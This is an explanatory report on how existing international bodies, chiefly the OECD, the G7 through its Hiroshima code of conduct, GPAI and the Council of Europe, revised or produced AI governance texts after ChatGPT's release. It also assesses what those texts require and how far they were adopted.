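# How Existing International Bodies Took Up AI Governance after ChatGPT

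## The demand for international AI rules in 2023 and the bodies already at work

International AI governance consists of the rules, standards and institutions that states use to deal with artificial intelligence jointly. Officials and academics had worked on it since the mid-2010s with little public attention. That changed after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text in reply to ordinary questions. During 2023, heads of government took up the subject, and scientists, companies and diplomats proposed new international institutions to handle it.

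Much of what followed came from existing bodies, meaning those that were working on AI before ChatGPT appeared. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised the AI principles it had adopted in 2019. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers and asked the OECD to monitor it. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) joined its work with the OECD's. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, finished a treaty. It is less clear why these four bodies did so much of the work. They may have seized an opportunity that newcomers were too slow to take, or governments may have picked them for reasons of cost or control. They may also have been finishing work that their members had scheduled years earlier and would have finished without ChatGPT.

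### What changed in 2023

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2023) compared this with printed books, which took more than fifty years to spread across Europe.

An early and prominent demand for action was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI. A footnote cited the OECD's existing principles as legal precedent for demanding safe systems. Two months later, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected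 the most powerful future systems to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted to exempt models below a high capability threshold.

On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity, and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models for it. He also listed "entry points" the UN already had, including a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, its educational and cultural agency. The only new body he could announce himself was an advisory board, which was to report on options by the end of the year.

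The European Union also reached a deal on its AI Act, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Stanford HAI's *Policy and governance*, a chapter in a yearly index of AI trends, reports 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. These counts are rough, since the next year's edition reports only 1,557 mentions for 2023, and 1,889 for 2024. Mentions rose within each edition, but comparing the first edition's 2023 figure with the second's 2024 figure would suggest a fall.

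Political scientists call a moment like this a policy window, a short period in which a problem has political attention and prepared proposals are available for adoption. John Kingdon developed the idea in a 1984 book on American federal politics. He described three streams that run separately most of the time. The problem stream consists of issues competing for attention, which shifts quickly between them. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft, circulate and water down for years, often before anyone in power has asked for them. The politics stream includes the public mood, changes of government and the willingness of those in office to act. Major change requires all three to meet. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress how often this fails to happen. Many windows open, but most close unused because attention moves on faster than people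 can work out a solution from scratch.

Applied to AI in 2023, this suggests that organisations that already had principles, a committee and scheduled meetings had an advantage. They could respond within months, while the backers of a new agency first had to find members and a budget. But the framework is easy to fit to almost any story after the fact. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics fault many applications for failing to define and measure the central concepts. Applying the framework to international organisations also extends it beyond what Kingdon studied. A document that appeared in 2023 is weak evidence of a policy window, because it might have been due that year anyway. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the phrase "window of opportunity" about 2023,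 which shows that officials saw a chance to act, but not how much they would have done without one.

### Soft law, treaties and mandates

A treaty is an agreement that legally binds the states that ratify it. Soft law consists of written commitments, such as principles and codes, that carry an expectation of compliance but no legal duty. It is usually quicker to produce and easier to ignore, because no parliament has to ratify it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) places the two on a continuum. It also distinguishes three ways AI rules can arise. Officials can reinterpret an old rule to cover AI, add a provision to an existing text, or write a new framework. States took the second route for self-driving vehicles in 2015, when they amended a 1968 road traffic convention.

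An international body needs a mandate, a task authorised by its member states, before it can write such rules. Mandates differ greatly in breadth, which matters for any claim about what ChatGPT caused. The committee that now oversees the OECD's AI work dates back to a resolution of 1 April 1982, according to terms of reference that the OECD (2024) issued for its outside AI experts. It began as a committee on information, computers and communications, and its remit expanded to include AI as the technology developed. The expert network under it has a narrower mandate. The network first met in early 2020, and the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) record that the committee has renewed the network's mandate every year since. A renewal in 2023 would therefore have been routine, but a new task that year might be stronger evidence of ChatGPT's influence.

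No single body was in charge of AI before 2023, and none has been since. Tallberg and colleagues describe the arrangement as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with none in charge of the others. Trade, by contrast, has the World Trade Organization at its centre. In a regime complex, a government that dislikes the membership or pace of one body can take its proposal to another. Using an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, Tallberg and colleagues count 166 AI governance initiatives from international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 from national authorities. International organisations had become the larger source by 2020. The number of initiatives is a poor guide to their effect, but it does show that many organisations were already working on AI governance when people called for international action in 2023.

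### The four bodies before ChatGPT

The OECD has 38 member countries, mostly wealthy democracies in Europe, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific. The European Union also takes part. China and India are not members, but the OECD's *Members and partners* lists both as Key Partners, which join policy discussions and surveys. Ambassadors from the member countries sit on the governing Council, which acts mainly through Decisions and Recommendations. According to the OECD, Decisions are legally binding on every member that does not abstain, while Recommendations express a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to carry them out. The Council used the weaker instrument for AI, adopting the *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, on 22 May 2019. It contains the OECD AI Principles, which promote trustworthy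 AI that respects human rights and democratic values. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

By its own timeline, the OECD then launched an online observatory of national AI policies in 2020, published a report in 2021 on how governments were applying its AI principles, and issued a framework for classifying AI systems in February 2022. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, it created its first official working party on AI governance. The members are mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy, and the OECD's *About AIGO* lists their tasks as analysing national policies, assessing AI's impact, supervising data collection and anticipating future developments. The OECD had no power to inspect an AI company or to penalise a government that disregarded the principles.

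The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) grew out of a Canadian and French initiative in the G7 and started in June 2020 with fourteen countries and the European Union as members. The founding members included India and Singapore, which were not in the OECD. Four more countries joined before the end of that year. GPAI brought together experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society, who produced reports and practical projects on subjects such as responsible AI. It could advise its members but could not impose obligations on them. It was never fully separate from the OECD, which hosted its secretariat.

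The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Its presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it organises the meetings and shapes the agenda. The G7 cannot make law, but its leaders can make public promises and ask better-staffed organisations to do the follow-up work, especially the OECD, which already supplies the group with data, analysis and standards. G7 ministers discussed AI in Japan in 2016 and in Italy in 2017. In June 2018, at Charlevoix in Canada, the leaders adopted a common vision for AI with twelve commitments on matters such as economic growth, trust and inclusion. These were general aims for governments rather than instructions to companies that train advanced models.

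The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. Its 46 member states include all the EU's members as well as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that enforces it. Its strongest instrument is the treaty, or convention, which non-European countries can often join too. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, and the Council cannot make a member sign. In September 2019 the members' foreign ministers set up a committee to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Tallberg and colleagues write that by 2021 the Council had laid the groundwork for the world's first legally binding AI treaty. None of the other three bodies was preparing a treaty.

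### What a new institution would have meant

In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described four models for international institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known about the opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance; its precedents include the IAEA and the civil aviation agency. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers, computing power and access to models for technical safety work, following the example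 of the physics laboratory CERN. Each model had a serious difficulty. The commission would face political pressure without a mature science to help it resist, and the governance organisation would have to persuade states to take part while its standards went out of date quickly. The collaborative risked spreading dangerous technology, and the safety project might draw scarce researchers away from the companies building the models. The group wrote that existing or new institutions could fill these roles, and left the choice open.

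Ho and colleagues also mapped what existing bodies were doing. They placed the OECD, GPAI, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, under a single function, building consensus on opportunities and risks. International standards organisations had begun work on norms and technical standards, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The researchers found little implementation support, oversight or certification anywhere. On this evidence, there were enough places to discuss AI in 2023, but few bodies had the authority and the means to check whether a government or a company had done what it promised.

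### Three questions for every case

An international body's announcement about AI after November 2022 could reflect a new task, a small addition to an existing one, or no new work. Three questions help tell these apart.

1. Did the body already have a mandate for the work before ChatGPT? The best evidence is a dated decision by its member states. A broad mandate to study AI counts for less than a decision to produce the particular text, since the OECD's committee could have taken up almost any digital subject under its general remit.

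2. What did the body add because of ChatGPT? Candidates include provisions on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), an earlier deadline, or the involvement of heads of government. Timing alone is not enough, and drafts from before November 2022 are worth more than later statements about urgency.

3. Did the result create any new power, money or staff? Power here means the authority to require something of a state or company, or to check on it. Soft law can still have effects without any of these, for instance when legislators copy its definitions into national law, but those effects depend on decisions that the body itself does not control.

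## The OECD revises its AI definition and principles

The OECD amended its 2019 Recommendation on AI twice in the eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. In November 2023, ahead of schedule, its Council rewrote the definition of an AI system. In May 2024 the Council revised the principles, meeting a deadline it had set in 2019.

### The text of 2019

The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for everyone who plays an active part in building or running AI systems:

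- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The other half has five recommendations for governments: to invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape a policy environment that enables it, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. A short list of definitions comes before both halves.

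The OECD wrote its original AI definition and principles in about a year. In May 2018, its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group. The group had more than fifty members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it in May.

The G20 leaders welcomed the principles that June but only took note of the five recommendations, though they annexed all ten points to their Osaka declaration. China, Russia and India had not adhered to the Recommendation itself by the end of 2023. The G20 text is a separate document, so the OECD's later revisions did not change it.

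### The definition, phrase by phrase

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces the OECD's definition to a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The 2019 version described a machine that pursues objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. That description suits a system that scores loan applications but is awkward for a chatbot, which learns from vast amounts of text and can write poems on request.

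| 2019 | November 2023 | What the change does for generative models |
|---|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Covers aims that a model picks up in training and that nobody wrote down |
| "make" outputs, with no mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Covers replies to a prompt, whether a person or a machine supplies it |
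| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Brings in text, images, audio and video |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Nothing specific; the new word matches other international texts |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Covers models that go on changing once they are in use |

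The OECD describes the addition of "content" as a clarification, which implies that it thought the old definition already covered generative systems. Arguably it did, since a language model works by predicting the next piece of text. But few readers would call a finished essay or a fake photograph a prediction, and a company could have argued that a law built on the 2019 wording didn't cover its generative system. Lawmakers have since relied on the word "infers" to separate AI from ordinary software.

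### Why the OECD could move in months

Drafts on AI normally start in the working party created in 2022, then go to the Digital Policy Committee and then to the Council. Under the OECD's founding convention of 1960, the Council makes recommendations by mutual agreement of all members. If a member abstains, the text applies to the others, but any member can block it by objecting.

The working party and the committee met in joint session, and the committee approved the draft definition on 16 October 2023. The Council adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. Officials had already spent time on earlier drafts, so the whole process took longer, but it was still quick for a body that needs agreement among 38 governments. This was partly because the officials already had a standing forum and the dispute was confined to a couple of sentences. Probably the most important reason is that a government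 gives up very little by accepting a non-binding definition, which makes consensus easier to reach.

The EU's AI Act may have influenced the timing of the new definition as much as ChatGPT did. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to put the new definition into the Act. EU negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, so the definition would have come too late for them if the OECD had left it for its general review in 2024. The word "content" shows that generative AI influenced the wording, but the Act's timetable is a good explanation for why the OECD revised the definition that autumn.

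The general review was due by May 2024, because in 2019 the Council had told the committee to report within five years on how the Recommendation was working. The committee's report is dated 24 April 2024, and ministers adopted the revised principles on 3 May. The OECD would therefore have reviewed its principles in 2024 even without ChatGPT, though it is unlikely to have reached the same conclusions. The next report is due within five years of the revision, and later ones at least every ten years.

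### The principles after May 2024

The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024) gives the old wording of each principle and the OECD's reasons for changing it.

The boldest addition is that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The 2019 text already called for AI systems to function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk. The OECD tied the addition to discussions of humans losing control of AI at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The Council had scheduled the review before any such summit existed, so the addition is fairly clear evidence that post-ChatGPT politics influenced the revision. The clause is loosely worded, since it calls for mechanisms to be in place "as appropriate" and does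 not specify who decides when harm is undue.

The OECD addressed misinformation in two of the revised principles because generative models produce increasingly convincing fakes. The human rights principle now includes addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, while respecting freedom of expression. Under the safety principle, mechanisms should be in place, where technically feasible, to strengthen information integrity, meaning people's ability to obtain accurate and varied information. The OECD also widened the safeguards in the human rights principle to cover deliberate or accidental misuse and uses that a system's makers did not intend.

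The OECD added responsible business conduct to the accountability principle. Under the revised principle, companies should manage risks together with their suppliers, their users and others affected, and the listed risks now include breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. Much of the rest of the principle comes from the 2019 text, where the passages on tracing data and decisions, and on managing risk at every stage of a system's life, were under safety. The OECD also narrowed "bias" to "harmful bias".

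The 2024 revision strengthened the transparency principle in one respect and weakened it in another. Developers should now explain a system's capabilities and limitations, and the sources of its data. But the 2019 text called for giving people harmed by a decision plain information on the factors and logic behind it, so that they could challenge it. The 2024 text calls for that plain information only "where feasible and useful". People who are harmed should still get information that lets them challenge the output, but the text no longer requires it to be plain. The new version will be easier to comply with for developers of large models whose workings nobody can fully explain.

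Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, counts three new provisions in the update and classes the other changes as amendments or relocations. The update kept the ten-part structure and the verb "should" throughout. It made modest additions to the recommendations for governments, covering open-source tools, environmental sustainability and making their rules work together across borders. The principles still apply to all kinds of AI and set no special duties for the most capable models.

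In December 2023, the OECD sent its working party's delegates a questionnaire that reused questions it had put to G7 members. Most of those who replied were positive about the principles, but some found them too general to turn into practical measures. Several said the principles would not be enough against the risks of advanced AI without regulation, and one doubted their effectiveness for frontier systems in particular. Only 17 respondents answered the question on the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the one on its risks, at a time when 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation. The OECD concluded that the text was "fit for purpose overall".

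### From the OECD's text into law

The definition has been adopted more widely than the principles. The AI Act's version, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, repeats 29 consecutive words of the OECD's, from "for explicit or implicit objectives" to "physical or virtual environments". The EU's main change was to move autonomy and adaptiveness into the same sentence as the rest of the definition. In doing so, it used the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped from its 2019 definition in the 2023 revision.

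The definition of AI in the Council of Europe's treaty, the Framework Convention, is even closer to the OECD's. The wording quoted in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, is the same except that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence an environment.

The Council of Europe acknowledges borrowing from the OECD more openly than the EU does. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) states that the drafters drew their definition from the one the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023. It also credits recent OECD work for its list of the stages in an AI system's life, from planning to retirement. Recital 12 of the AI Act, part of its preamble, calls for a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations but does not name the OECD. Even so, the 29 words the definitions share are too many to be a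 coincidence, and the OECD's version came first.

The EU takes part in the OECD's work, and most EU member states sit on the OECD Council, which had to agree to the definition. The same governments helped write the wording at the OECD and then enacted it in EU law, so it would be too simple to credit the OECD alone. The OECD gave them a place to settle the wording with the United States, Japan and others before it became law.

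Even where the texts share wording, a borderline program could count as AI under one and not another. The Act's recital and the treaty's explanatory report both exclude software that only follows rules written by people, such as a simple tax calculator, but the OECD's definition does not explicitly exclude such software. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the Act's definition, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively. The treaty's drafters wrote that their definition was not meant to have universal meaning.

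### What a non-binding text can do

By May 2024 the Recommendation had 47 adherents, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024). Neither revision made it legally binding on them.

The OECD argues that common terms make national laws compatible. Its overview page for the principles lists the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among the users of its definition and its description of the AI system lifecycle, and presents this as a foundation for "global interoperability between jurisdictions". The Council of Europe's drafters gave much the same reason for borrowing the definition. A company that sells software in several countries does save work if they all use the same test to decide whether its product is AI. But the definition only settles what a law covers, so two countries can share it and still impose quite different duties, or none.

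The evidence that the principles themselves changed government behaviour is weaker. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 adherents had one by January 2024. The OECD's database then held about 850 policy initiatives from adherents and the EU. However, national contact points report these initiatives themselves, and AI was becoming a bigger political subject throughout the period. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the principles in their strategies, which is better evidence than the totals but is also self-reported.

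### Counting AI incidents

The OECD has built a public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, to track harm to people from AI, which policy counts measure poorly. A private foundation supported the work. The groundwork again predates ChatGPT, as experts discussed early versions of the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) in workshops between July and October 2022.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the database works. A commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events. A small language model discards AI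 events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The larger model then labels the individual articles about each event, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the summary and merges duplicates.

In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards and was still labelled "beta". The figure is best read as a measure of news coverage. Entries dated 2 December include Elon Musk's warnings that AI could destroy humanity and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes, both filed as hazards. Another entry from that date, filed as an incident, is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, which was by then more than a year old. The OECD warns that the system is likely to treat articles appearing more than four days after an event as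 a new event.

Trends in the database are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the OECD's system, found that the number of reported incidents was rising while their share of all AI events held steady. The live page now shows incidents falling as a share of AI news. Neither result shows that AI has become safer, because the total volume of AI news has grown so much. The database is more useful for seeing which harms attract attention. For that purpose, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

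The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Without these sources, harms that no journalist hears about will stay out of the database, because the Recommendation does not require companies or governments to report them.

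## The G7 writes a code of conduct in five months

Between 20 May and 30 October 2023, the G7's members wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. The group's 2018 vision for AI had set aims for governments but gave developers little to follow. The G7 had no deadline for revisiting it, whereas the OECD would have reviewed its own AI principles in 2024 even without ChatGPT.

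### From one sentence to a code

The Hiroshima Process began as a single sentence in the communiqué that G7 leaders issued on 20 May. *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), from Japan's Cabinet Office, contains an extract in which that sentence is part of a long paragraph that also covers virtual worlds, quantum technology and child safety online. The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group to discuss generative AI by the end of the year, with help from the OECD and GPAI. They suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use. They encouraged the OECD to analyse policy and GPAI to run practical projects, but did not ask anyone to write a code.

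The G7's digital ministers had already discussed responsible AI in late April and had an action plan for making countries' tools for trustworthy AI work together. But the working group was new, and the leaders explained that generative AI had become "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors". ChatGPT's influence is therefore easier to see here than in the OECD's revisions.

On 31 May, eleven days after the communiqué, the European Union and the United States announced a similar plan at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden. The European Commission's Margrethe Vestager promised a draft voluntary AI code within weeks, which companies could then sign. No separate EU–US code followed. Both sides were already taking part in the Hiroshima Process, and the G7's code effectively replaced theirs. Like the EU–US plan, the G7 code was voluntary and a stopgap until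 governments had firmer rules, but it had the support of Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom from the start.

Over the summer the OECD's staff surveyed the G7 members. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents the answers as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. In a statement of 7 September, the G7 ministers reported that the members' main concerns were transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety (G7, 2023). They committed themselves to a code for developers, calling it "one of the most urgent priorities for global society", and published ten draft principles to base it on.

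The leaders welcomed the finished code 53 days later, in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The accompanying International Guiding Principles have the same 11 headings but less detail. Some changes since September made the text firmer. The draft had asked for safety measures before release, but developers should now manage risks throughout a system's life and deal with incidents and misuse. Other changes weakened the text, so that watermarking now applies only "where technically feasible" and developers should adopt international technical standards "where appropriate". The eleventh heading, on personal data and intellectual property, was new, although the leaders had raised copyright in May.

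The drafters worked quickly partly because they could borrow from voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from seven AI companies in July. These included a promise to publish reports on new models. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) quotes the American wording, under which those reports should cover "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use". The same 13 words appear in the G7 code. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, praised the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for extending the July commitments beyond the United States.

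On 1 December 2023 the G7 ministers completed the Comprehensive Policy Framework (G7, 2023), which comprised the OECD's report, the Guiding Principles, the code, and joint projects such as a contest for ideas to counter disinformation. They extended the 11 principles, where relevant, to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI. They also added a twelfth, on using such systems responsibly and improving people's digital skills. The ministers called the package the "first successful international framework" of its kind. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) considered it a promising sign of international alignment. The package aligned the members' aims more than their laws, since the ministers accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members".

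### What the 11 actions ask for

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a few words determine how much each action requires.

| Subject | Action | Wording that sets the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | 1. Test systems and reduce risks before and after release | "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate" |
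| | 2. Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release | "should" monitor; "encouraged to consider" rewards for people who report flaws |
| | 8. Put safety research first | "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" |
| Openness | 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limits | "should", "for all new significant releases" |
| | 4. Share information on risks and incidents | "should", "as appropriate" |
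| | 5. Write and publish risk management policies | "expected to establish and disclose" |
| Security | 6. Protect models from theft and leaks | "should also have in place measures" |
| Content and data | 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | "where technically feasible" |
| | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | "encouraged to take appropriate measures" |
| Wider benefits | 9. Work on problems such as climate, health and education | "should prioritize" |
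| | 10. Help develop technical standards and use them | "encouraged to contribute" |

Even where the code uses "commit", apparently its strongest verb, it does not require developers to achieve any particular result. Under the testing action, they commit to paying attention to a list of dangers and to working with others to assess and adopt measures against them. The dangers include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city or industry. None of these was among the topics the leaders suggested in May. The G7 did not specify how much risk is too much, or which test results should stop a release.

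The action on personal data and intellectual property has the weakest wording. Developers are "encouraged" to respect copyright and other rights. The G7 adds that they should comply with the law, which they are already required to do.

The code comes closest to a ban in its preamble, which says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 did not define "substantial". It also set no threshold for an "advanced" system, so a mid-sized developer cannot tell from the text whether the code applies to it. President Biden's executive order, issued the same day, was more precise. According to Bommasani and colleagues, its reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained on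 biological data.

### Complying with the code and breaking it

Suppose that a developer releases a new flagship model. To comply with the action on public reporting, it would publish a transparency report on the model and keep it up to date. The report should describe:

- the tests it ran for risks to safety, security, society and human rights
- what the model can do, and where its limits make it unsuitable
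- the model's likely effects, such as bias or threats to privacy
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses

The report should also be clear enough for customers to use the model properly. Publishing nothing would be an obvious breach. A thin report is harder to judge because the G7 introduced the report's contents with "for example", so a developer that leaves out its red-teaming results could argue that it has still complied. The G7 also set no deadline, so it is unclear whether a report published six months after the model would count.

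The action on security requires more work, most of it out of public view. A developer would assess its cybersecurity risks, run a process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and watch for employees who might steal or leak secrets. It would also keep the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in a secure environment that few people can enter, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Letting all staff download the weights would breach the code on any reasonable reading. A theft would not prove a breach, because the developer's defences need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", and outsiders would seldom know enough about those defences to judge whether they met that standard.

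Nobody has the authority to rule on such a case, and the G7 set no penalty for a breach. Its members promised only to propose monitoring tools, which later became a questionnaire run by the OECD.

### Support without signatures

The leaders called on developers to commit to the code, but companies did not sign it, and some issued statements instead. Inflection AI listed all 11 actions on the day the code came out and wrote, "we support them all". In December the ministers thanked the organisations that had made such statements and planned a website listing those that commit to the code. In early 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies had not signed on to the code because they already had national commitments.

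Two national codes from 2023 did have named backers. By September 2023, 15 companies had accepted the White House commitments. Canada's industry ministry published its code that month, and 22 organisations had endorsed it by February 2024. Bommasani and colleagues compared what developers were expected to disclose under these two codes and the G7 code. They took 100 transparency indicators they had designed for rating AI companies and counted how many each code required. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself; and its use and impact after release.

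| Voluntary code | Named backers by February 2024 | Resources | Model | Use and impact | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code | None | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian code | 22 organisations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | 15 companies | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The G7 code matched the most indicators of the three, but only 12 out of 100. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators had agreed but not yet published, matched 30. The largest gap in the G7 code is in resources, since developers could follow it without disclosing anything about the data behind their models. In its revised principles three months later, the OECD did ask for information on data sources.

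These scores cover only transparency, so they do not show which code would best prevent accidents or theft. They are also counts, so they do not reflect how firmly each provision is worded. For example, Canada's code tells developers to keep a database of incidents reported after release, while the G7's only encourages them to keep "appropriate documentation".

### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

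Japan kept the process going after its presidency ended. At an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group for governments inside and outside the G7. About 50 countries and regions had joined by then, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the group had 69 countries and the European Union as members as of August 2026.

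Members of the Friends Group support the "spirit" of the process, in the words of *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, but take on no duty to apply the code at home. This light commitment probably helps explain the group's broad membership. In October 2025 it included India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Vietnam, none of which belongs to the OECD, but not China or Russia.

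The Partners' Community, which Japan added in February 2025, does the same for companies, international organisations and civil society groups. It began with 16 members and had 52 by October 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the World Bank and SaferAI, a European non-profit that works on managing AI risks. Meta was not on the list in October 2025. Partners support the spirit of the process and the Friends Group's activities, but joining does not commit them to the 11 actions.

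Turnout shows active interest better than membership totals do. When the Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026, 34 of its 66 members came and nine sent ministers, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Of the 38 partner organisations, 32 took part.

The meeting produced an action plan, which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes as entirely voluntary. It consists mainly of workshops, seminars and websites. Some of the work is new and could make the code more useful abroad, such as a project by Singapore and Japan to compare the code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. The World Bank and Japan planned AI courses for member countries. A Korean preparatory school is one of three leaders of a study comparing the process with other governance frameworks.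 Several companies' entries describe what they were already doing, such as Anthropic's, which lists its existing transparency website, economic index and safety policy.

### What later presidencies did with it

Each country that has chaired the G7 since 2023 has endorsed the process, but for different purposes. Italy concentrated on monitoring. In March 2024, its ministers' meeting in Trento tasked the OECD with developing tools to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP is an American non-profit and a member of the Partners' Community. The G7 leaders backed the work at their Apulia summit that June, and ministers reviewed a trial version in October.

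Canada used the Hiroshima Process to promote AI adoption. At Kananaskis in June 2025, the leaders launched a plan to help businesses take up AI and cited the process as a way to "foster trust". By then it was part of a policy for economic growth, whereas in 2023 the leaders had stressed managing risks alongside the benefits. Before the summit, CAIDP had instead urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments would not provide "the legal clarity needed to protect human rights".

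France returned to the risks of the most capable models in 2026. In May, the G7's digital ministers issued a declaration commending the OECD's revised questionnaire for developers and welcoming the growth of the Friends Group. At the Evian summit in June, heads of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders in a working session for the first time, according to the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group (2026).

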